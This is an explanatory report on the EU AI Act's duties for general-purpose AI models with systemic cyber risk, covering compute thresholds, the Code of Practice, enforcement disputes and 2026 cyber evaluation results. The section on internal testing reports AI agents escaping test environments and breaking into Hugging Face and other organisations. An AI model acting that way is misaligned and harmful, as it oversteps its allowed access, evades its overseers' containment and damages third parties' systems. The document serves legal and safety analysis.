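# EU rules for general-purpose AI models with systemic cyber risk, and how the Commission assesses new capabilities

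## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and who enforces them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly in all 27 member states, without needing national laws to implement it. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Most of the Act concerns products that use AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. A shorter part, Chapter V, concerns the large models on which many such products run. *Article 55* gives providers of the most capable models four extra duties. The dangers these providers must assess include large-scale cyberattacks carried out with a model's help.

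The numbered articles of an EU regulation are binding. The recitals, numbered paragraphs printed before the articles, explain what the lawmakers meant and help courts interpret the text, but they create no duties of their own.

### Models, systems and systemic risk

An AI model is the trained core of an AI product, made up of numerical weights and the code that runs them to turn an input into an output. An AI system is what a person or another program uses, usually a model with an interface, tools, instructions and filters around it. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, gives OpenAI's GPT‑5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of general-purpose models. ChatGPT, the application most people use to reach OpenAI's models, is an AI system.

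The EU has separate rules, and often separate supervisors, for AI models and AI systems. Newcomers regularly confuse the terms "high-risk", which applies to systems, and "systemic risk", which applies to models. A system is classed as high-risk mainly because of what people use it for, such as hiring or policing, while a model's systemic risk depends on what it can do. A model can therefore pose systemic risk even if nobody builds a high-risk system on it.

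Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies whether customers download the model or use it only over the internet. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion is in tension with Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. This matters most when a model causes damage while its developer is still testing it.

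Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve. In practice, a model trained with more than a set amount of computation counts as having such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to those high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model into the products and services that others build with it. The impact may come from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

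The definition does not mention cyberattacks, but Recital 110 lists offensive cyber capabilities, such as the ways a model can help people discover vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker into a computer system), exploit them, or use them in an operation. A model that can merely write passable phishing emails would probably not meet the definition on that ground, since many ordinary models can do the same. A model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in widely used software comes much closer, because only the strongest models do this well, the harm to public security is foreseeable, and products built on the model may also have the ability.

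The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A company in California that offers its model to customers in France is therefore also a provider.

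### The duties, and two meanings of "cyber risk"

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document the model, give certain information to the authorities and to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Most providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. For models with systemic risk, Article 55(1) of the AI Act adds four duties:

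- (a) Evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, and the provider must document it.
- (b) Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources.
- (c) Keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them with possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate.
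- (d) Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for its physical infrastructure.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) observed that a provider could not tell from the Act alone what assessing and mitigating systemic risk means in practice. The voluntary Code of Practice is meant to fill that gap.

"Cyber risk" has two meanings here, and they require different work. The first is harm done with the model, when a user, or the model itself acting as an agent, attacks someone else's computers. The Code calls the risk of a model enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks of this kind "cyber offence", and points (a) and (b) cover it. The second is harm done to the model, when someone steals its weights, tampers with it or attacks the servers that run it. Point (d) covers this risk.

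A provider can protect its model well against theft but do little to prevent its use in cyberattacks, or the reverse. Securing a data centre, for example, does not stop a paying customer from using the model to break into a hospital's network. However, weak protection against theft undoes much of the work to prevent cyberattacks, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the provider's filters and monitoring.

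When enforcement began, the European Commission named cyber offence among the large-scale harms that providers must address, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

### Who supervises providers

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, and it does so through its AI Office. Article 3(47) of the AI Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

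The AI Office may not have enough people for the task. In 2026 lawmakers added a sentence to Article 64 that entitles the office to adequate resources, but they specified no amount and made the entitlement subject to the ordinary EU budget procedure.

Several other bodies advise or assist:

- The AI Board brings together one representative from each member state. It advises and coordinates, and has no power to give orders to providers. Its main part in the rules for models has been to assess the Code of Practice alongside the Commission.
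- The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts whom the Commission selects. It advises the AI Office, and national authorities that ask for help, and it can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. It started late: according to the European Commission, the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.
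- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has no power to enforce the rules for models, although cyberattacks are its subject. Under the Act it holds a permanent seat on the advisory forum, a body made up mostly of companies, civil society groups and academics. Its operational work on vulnerabilities and incidents rests on other EU laws.

National authorities supervise most AI systems but cannot enforce the duties of model providers. They may still receive incident reports under point (c). Member states had to name their single points of contact by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list included contacts for only eight of the 27, by Marcelin's count.

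The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office also generally supervises a system when the same company or corporate group develops both the system and its model, and it supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, but a national authority supervises a retailer's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model.

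### The timetable, and what the 2026 Omnibus changed

The duties came first and the power to enforce them a year later.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties start for general-purpose AI models placed on the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its powers to investigate, order measures and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must bring models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance |

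During the year in between, providers had legal duties that nobody could enforce. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the AI Office received information from providers during this time and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them about how they assess and mitigate systemic risk. The AI Office plans to continue these talks as its "first tool of choice" and to use its formal powers where talks are not enough.

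The 2027 date applies only to models that were on the market before August 2025. These include GPT‑4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which CSET listed in the systemic-risk category. A model that first reached the EU market in 2026 had to comply from its first day. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises companies to determine the timeline for each model and document the basis for their analysis.

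The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Reports that the EU "delayed the AI Act" refer to this postponement. The amendment did not change the definitions, duties or dates set out above for general-purpose models, or the articles on the Commission's powers over those models and on fines for their providers.

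The Omnibus changed the AI Office's responsibility for AI systems and added Articles 75a to 75d, which allow the Office to inspect a company's premises in the EU, accept binding commitments, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These articles concern AI systems and do not expand the Commission's powers over the models themselves.

Older copies of the Act still circulate widely. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 has the identifier CELEX 02024R1689-20260727, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows how the wording changed, with additions in green and deletions in red.

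### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice in a process open to many interested parties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, Safety and Security, is for providers of models with systemic risk and contains the commitments on cyber offence and on protecting the model.

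Signing the Code is voluntary. Until a harmonised standard is published, Article 55(2) of the AI Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they fulfil their four duties. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. A company that complies with one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers.

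The Code gives signatories a recognised way to prove compliance, but it gives them no immunity, and they are still bound by Article 55. The Commission issued an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reports, and the AI Board agreed that it was adequate. CSET wrote at the time that following the Code would bring a presumption of conformity, and expected the Commission to adopt it through an implementing act, a binding legal measure. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve codes this way, and its recital 41 states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity.

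In September 2026, the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies and organisations that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has the same commitments on cyber offence as the full signatories but must prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported a higher number for the first day. The drop has more than one possible explanation, since signatories may withdraw at any time and the Commission warns that new signatures can take time to appear. Signatories do not necessarily have a model with systemic risk, and several are small firms.

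Meta is the most prominent company not to have signed. It announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it was still missing from the list in September 2026. Some confusion arose in the summer of 2026, when Meta accepted a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*). That code has no bearing on cyber risk. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. If they place models with systemic risk on the EU market, they have the same four duties as any other provider.

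According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its supervision of signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and it trusts them more because they are open about their measures. Providers that don't sign must report their own measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares their measures with those in the Code. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models throughout a model's life, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

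The European Commission also promised that if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing the Code, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and help them adhere. It explained that the Code had only just appeared and companies needed time, for instance to put cybersecurity measures in place. By December 2026 the Code was almost a year and a half old, so this is a much weaker reason for a provider to ask for more time.

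## Deciding whether a model is covered

Article 55's four extra duties bind a company only if its general-purpose model carries systemic risk and the company places that model on the EU market. Arithmetic is enough to determine whether most large models carry systemic risk, but it is harder to decide whether a company has placed a model on the EU market. Lawyers and the Commission openly disagreed about this in October 2026, after models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers.

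The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets both conditions. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission also acknowledges that each case will need its own assessment.

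### Is the model general-purpose?

As an indicative test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text (including computer code) or speech, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is one basic calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. In exceptional cases, a model's capabilities override the test. For example, under the guidelines, a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules.

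By the same reasoning, a model that could only search source code for flaws would not be covered, however dangerous it was. Few models that are good at hacking are likely to be that narrow, because breaking into a network also requires reading documentation, planning and writing programs.

### The presumption above 10^25 operations

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text as amended to July 2026, gives two grounds for classifying a general-purpose model as having systemic risk. Point (a) of Article 51(1) covers models with high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Point (b) covers models that the Commission decides have equivalent capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act.

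Judging capabilities directly is slow and open to dispute, so Article 51(2) adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The European Commission's March 2025 Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, puts the cost of such training at tens of millions of euros.

For a large "dense" language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

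C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in floating-point operations, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), counting repeats. The formula multiplies by six because, for each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct the parameters afterwards.

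| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion (4 × 10^11) | 15 trillion (1.5 × 10^13) | 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 3.6 × 10^25 | Above the threshold |
| 40 billion (4 × 10^10) | 15 trillion (1.5 × 10^13) | 6 × 4 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 3.6 × 10^24 | Below the threshold |

A 40-billion-parameter model would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. This is plausible, since two of the models in the guidelines' annex were trained on 36 trillion. With 36 trillion tokens, the model's estimated compute would be 8.6 × 10^24. The Commission allows an error of 30% in these estimates, so the true figure could be as high as 1.1 × 10^25. The Commission tells providers whose estimates fall below the threshold to keep monitoring their actual and expected compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

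The formula overstates the compute for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their providers can instead estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. The Commission's example for Nvidia's H100 chip assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, with 50% achieved on average. At that rate, 10,000 chips would cross the threshold in just over 23 days.

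The total covers more than the main training run, but the Commission leaves several things out:

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and all other computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and adversarial testing |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples that the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
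| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one | Training a larger "parent" model from which the provider distils this one |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |

The rules on distillation, which is training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, matter most for cyber risk. A provider must count the compute the larger model uses to generate private training data, but can leave out the far greater compute used to train the larger model itself. A distilled model could therefore acquire much of a leading model's hacking skill while its counted compute stays well below the threshold.

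### Contesting the presumption

A provider must notify the Commission, often before training ends, if its model meets the threshold or will meet it. In the same notification, the provider can argue that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk. The second paragraph on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires it to show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

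The provider bears the burden of proof. Its most promising argument is that the model does not match the most advanced models, despite the large amount of compute used to train it. The provider supports this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if the model is still in training. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If a model is only slightly above this threshold, its provider's case gets stronger each year, because the most advanced models keep improving while the threshold stays the same unless the Commission changes it.

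The Act does not settle whether a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models in only one field. If a model trails them in most subjects but matches them at exploiting software, its provider could hardly expect the Commission to accept an average score, because Recital 110 lists offensive cyber capabilities among the systemic risks.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider cannot avoid having its model classified as posing systemic risk by adding filters, training the model to refuse harmful requests or planning other mitigations. The provider can use these measures to fulfil its resulting duties under Article 55.

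Filing arguments does not suspend the duties. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and hears its response. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a). If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

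### Designating a smaller model

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
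- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

For cyber risk, the criterion on capabilities, autonomy and tools matters most. The European Commission notes in its questions and answers that a model below the state of the art may pose systemic risk through its "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Such a model may be much more dangerous than its chat answers suggest if it can run a network scanner, read the results and try again.

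The 40-billion-parameter model from the calculation above might turn out to find and exploit unknown software flaws as well as the best models do. Its compute of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP would still be too low to trigger the presumption. The provider would not have to notify the Commission either, because under the Commission's guidelines only compute thresholds trigger notification until it adopts further rules. In practice, the extra duties would apply only if the Commission designated the model.

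The text of Article 51 is wider than this practice. Point (a) depends on capabilities, and the compute figure only creates a presumption. If the small model really matches the most advanced ones, it arguably meets point (a) without any decision by the Commission. This affects when the duties start:

- If the Commission designates a model on the Annex XIII criteria, the provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision.
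- If the Commission designates a model because the provider should have notified it and failed to, the duties reach back to the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

A provider that finds such hacking capabilities in a small model therefore takes a risk by waiting for a decision. Telling the AI Office and beginning the Article 55 work would be safer. Designation is also a rather slow way to protect the public, because someone has to notice the capabilities, gather evidence and persuade the Commission. If the provider has published the weights in the meantime, nobody can recall the copies.

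The Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning a model to write attack code could use a tiny fraction of that compute and still change its cyber risk a great deal, so a company that does this may count as a provider even though it falls below the compute threshold.

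A provider must wait at least six months after an Annex XIII designation before asking the Commission to reassess it. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, the provider could first request reassessment on 1 September. If the Commission then maintained the designation, the provider would have to wait at least six months from that decision before asking again. The Commission is not obliged to reassess a model when a provider asks.

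Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the list exists or whether the Commission has designated any model. The Commission's page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list. A model that meets point (a) has systemic risk whether or not the Commission has listed it, so a model's absence from a list does not prove that it is exempt.

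### Placing a model on the market

Under Article 3(9) and (10), a model is placed on the market when it is first supplied commercially in the EU. The definition sets no minimum number of customers and does not require a public release. Most examples in the Commission's guidelines are ordinary ways of offering a model, such as a download, chatbot, mobile app, cloud service, or application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software call the model over the internet. Copying the model onto one customer's own servers also counts as placing it on the market.

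A model can also reach the EU market inside someone else's product. For example, if a developer supplies its model to a Canadian company, and that company builds the model into a system it sells in Spain, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market and the developer to be its provider. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, the Canadian company becomes the provider instead. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide from the law firm Weil, advises American providers that want to stay outside the Act to put this exclusion in their contracts.

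Under the guidelines, a company that uses a model only internally still places it on the market if that use is essential to what the company offers its customers, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Recital 97 excludes other purely internal uses, and Weil likewise says the Act generally does not apply to them. On the European Commission's reading, the exclusion does not cover models with systemic risk, so it is unavailable for the most capable models.

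### A preview for selected partners

The guidelines do not discuss previews that a developer offers only to chosen partners. Under the definition, however, the developer has fairly clearly placed the model on the market if at least one partner uses it in the EU, even if the public cannot sign up. For example, a security company in Germany might receive API access to look for flaws in its clients' software. The developer supplies the model, the partner uses it in the EU, and the setting is commercial even if access is free.

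The developer might reply that the preview still counts as testing. This argument is most convincing when the partner only tests the model on the developer's behalf, like an outside evaluator who attacks it for two weeks and reports the results. It is much less convincing when the partner relies on the model in its own business.

The developer might also argue that all its partners are outside the EU. It would then need to check where each partner's staff use the model and where the partner sells products that include it. An American bank that gives its Dublin office access would undermine the argument, and so would a partner that builds the model into a product for EU customers. A developer that wants to keep a preview off the EU market should prohibit both uses in the access terms and check that partners comply.

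### The exclusions for research and testing

Article 2(6) excludes AI models and systems developed and used only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception, which Recital 97 repeats.

Article 2(6) will rarely help a company testing its next commercial model, because science is not that model's sole purpose. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a preprint from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes using EU chemicals law to decide what counts as scientific research. That law separates small-scale experiments under controlled conditions from work to develop a product. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour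 would qualify for the exclusion, but research to make a company's models faster or more capable would not. Pistillo admits that scale is a doubtful guide, since some pure science, such as CERN's Large Hadron Collider, is enormous. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a general finding may later help to train a commercial model.

Article 2(8) is the more useful exclusion for developers, but it conflicts with two other provisions. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's development, and the notification duty can begin before training is complete. Both provisions would lose much of their purpose if nothing in the Act applied before release.

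The Commission resolves the conflict by using the model's lifecycle. According to its guidelines, the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which gives a model its general capabilities by training it on a large body of data. It includes all later development by the same provider, before and after release. The Code of Practice takes the same approach. As Pistillo quotes it, the Code calls for measures "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before the model reaches the market, and its signatories commit to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

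Signatories of the Code have accepted that their risk work begins before release. This does not settle whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company, because the Code only sets out ways to fulfil existing duties, and the Commission's questions and answers refer to duties during the development of models "intended for" the market.

Under the guidelines, the Commission regards every version that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If a company has released one version in the EU and is testing a more capable version from the same run, the Commission can consider the version under test to be already on the market. This reasoning does not apply to a model from a new pre-training run.

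### The dispute over internal testing

The arguments became urgent in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) repeats the competing views from that report.

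Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. Article 2(8) strongly supports his view. It covers "any" testing before release, and because it is binding, neither the Commission's guidelines nor a recital can override it.

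Scannell's argument has three weak points. "Very clearly" is too strong, because Articles 52 and 55 create duties that can start during development. He also asks whether the agent was "put into service", which is the Act's test for AI systems, but the test for general-purpose models is whether they were placed on the market. Finally, the exclusion covers only testing before release, so it offers little protection to a company that was testing a model already available in Europe or already using an unreleased model for everyday work.

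An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a different view, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison shows why a regulator would want this power, but not that the Act grants it. Placing on the market means supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose agent breaks into someone's servers is not supplying the servers' owner with anything. The Act uses the phrase "significant impact on the Union market" in its definition of systemic risk. The phrase helps determine which risks a provider must assess, but not when a model becomes subject to the law.

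Article 2(8) removes "testing in real world conditions" from the exclusion, but this probably does not help the Commission if a model escapes by accident. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental escape does not fit that description well.

The Commission has a better argument, which is that providers' duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement, as it told Soares (2026) in September for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. On this view, the breach at Hugging Face matters because it may reveal poor risk assessment during development, and the Commission does not have to prove that the escape itself put the model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with the official's assurance that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing. The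 AI Office's first information requests are also hard to reconcile with that assurance, because they covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission's positions are compatible if it believes the duties apply during testing but chooses to act only after an escape. It would still have to explain why Article 2(8) allows this.

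The lifecycle argument is weakest for a model that its developer never intends to release. If a model is never placed on the market, it has no provider under Article 3(3), and Article 55 binds only providers. This matters in practice because an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach, according to OpenAI's technical report as quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

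Pistillo argues that the Act covers most internal deployment of AI models. Putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service also places the model on the market. Leading developers nearly always use their models inside a system with tools and permissions, so most of their internal deployment would qualify. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act could then cover internal systems built on weaker models but leave out the most capable general-purpose models.

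The reasoning is plausible but depends on two uncertain steps. First, it uses a recital to widen Article 2(1)(a), which refers to putting AI systems into service but only to placing general-purpose models on the market. Second, it requires the model to be used in the EU, and Pistillo acknowledges that the meaning of "in the Union" is unclear. The argument may fail if only researchers in San Francisco use the model, but it is much stronger if engineers in the company's Paris office also use it to write code. Even in the Paris case, Article 2(8) would exclude the testing that came before this internal deployment.

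Gianmarco Gori, a lawyer at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office's powers reach while a company is still testing a model. He described the AI Act as product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market", which fit poorly when an unreleased model interacts with real systems.

The answer therefore depends on facts about each model:

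- **The model, or another version from the same pre-training run, is already on the EU market.** The Commission has a strong case that the duties apply, and the company will struggle to rely on the testing exclusion.
- **The model comes from a new run and the company intends to release it in the EU.** The Commission can argue that the duty to assess and reduce risk already applies, but Article 2(8) makes enforcement before release uncertain. Once the company releases the model, the AI Office can examine what it did during development.
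- **The company will never release the model.** The Act probably does not apply if the company only tests it. If staff in the EU use it for real work, or the company needs it to provide a product or service, the Act may apply.

A developer can prepare for any of these outcomes by recording which pre-training run each test model comes from, whether it plans to release the model in the EU, and who uses the model internally, for what work and in which countries. The Commission may soon have to defend its interpretation in formal proceedings. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open cases in December 2026, although the decision may slip into January.

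## Assessing and reducing a model's cyber risk

Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) follow its Safety and Security chapter to meet Article 55's duties on cyber risk. The chapter requires them to complete a full assessment before they place a model on the market. They repeat it when something important changes, such as the model's capabilities or the tools it can use. In the meantime, they run lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points chosen in advance, such as set amounts of training compute.

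The procedure is demanding, but the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

### What counts as cyber offence

Appendix 1.4 to the Code defines cyber offence as risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. A model can create this risk by significantly lowering the barriers for people who lack the skill or money for such attacks, or by letting capable attackers do much more damage. The Code gives four examples of how:

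- **Automated vulnerability discovery:** the model searches software for flaws.
- **Exploit generation:** it writes code that uses a flaw to break in.
- **Operational use:** it helps to carry out the attack, for instance by moving from one computer to the next inside a network.
- **Attack scaling:** it helps attackers hit many targets at once.

The words "large-scale" and "sophisticated" both narrow the definition. Mass phishing has scale but little sophistication. A model that needs a week of expert guidance to break into one server adds hardly any scale. The Code sets no figure for either term, so each signatory has to decide what qualifies and justify its decision.

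Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory must assess for every covered model. A signatory may conclude that the risk is low, but it must analyse the risk even if it built the model for other work.

A signatory does not need outside evaluators for a "similarly safe or safer" model, meaning one that is no more dangerous than a suitable reference model. The reference model must have been through the full assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the signatory must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm.

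### Scenarios and evidence from outside the model

The assessment begins with scenarios, accounts of how an attack could happen. Under the Code, signatories decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. A useful scenario names the attacker, the target and the points at which the model helps. "Criminals use AI against infrastructure" is too vague to test. It is also sensible to include a scenario in which nobody asks for an attack but the model, working as an agent, breaks into a system to finish its task.

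When evaluators later test the model, Appendix 3.2 requires them to draw out at least as much capability as the attackers in the provider's scenarios could. A provider whose scenarios include only amateurs can therefore run much weaker tests than one whose scenarios include a professional ransomware group.

Signatories then gather evidence that does not depend on the model, from sources such as research literature, incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. For cyber offence, this might include how quickly companies install security updates, how many organisations run the same product, and what other models on the market can already do. A provider needs this evidence to estimate how much its own model adds to the risk.

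### How signatories must test the model

Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that are at least state of the art, including some open-ended testing to look for unexpected abilities. The Code suggests methods such as benchmarks, simulations, and human uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without the model.

Appendix 3 sets three quality standards for tests. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test, which requires enough attempts and no test answers in the training data. External validity means the result is a fair guide to what the model would do outside the test. Reproducibility means someone else can repeat the test and get a consistent result.

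Evaluators must also make a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability, which the Code calls elicitation. They can give the model more computing time, better tools, improved instructions or extra training. They also need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, so that they don't mistake a refusal for a lack of skill.

Signatories must normally bring in qualified evaluators who are independent of the company. If a signatory searches early and still finds nobody suitable, it can go ahead without them, but it must count the lack of independent evaluation as an additional uncertainty.

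The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, counting design, debugging and analysis as well as the runs themselves.

### What the strongest tests of 2026 found

Much of the detailed public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation with no power to enforce EU rules. Its simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model exploits a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

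A capture-the-flag task tests specific skills in isolation, but a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack from beginning to end.

| Range | Target | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps to full takeover | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 with a newer version. GPT‑5.5: 3 of 10 |
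| Cooling Tower | A network with industrial control systems | Claude Mythos Preview: failed at first, then 3 of 10 with the newer version |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in | GPT‑6.2 Astra: 12 of 12. GPT‑6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs. GPT‑5.6 Sol: none |

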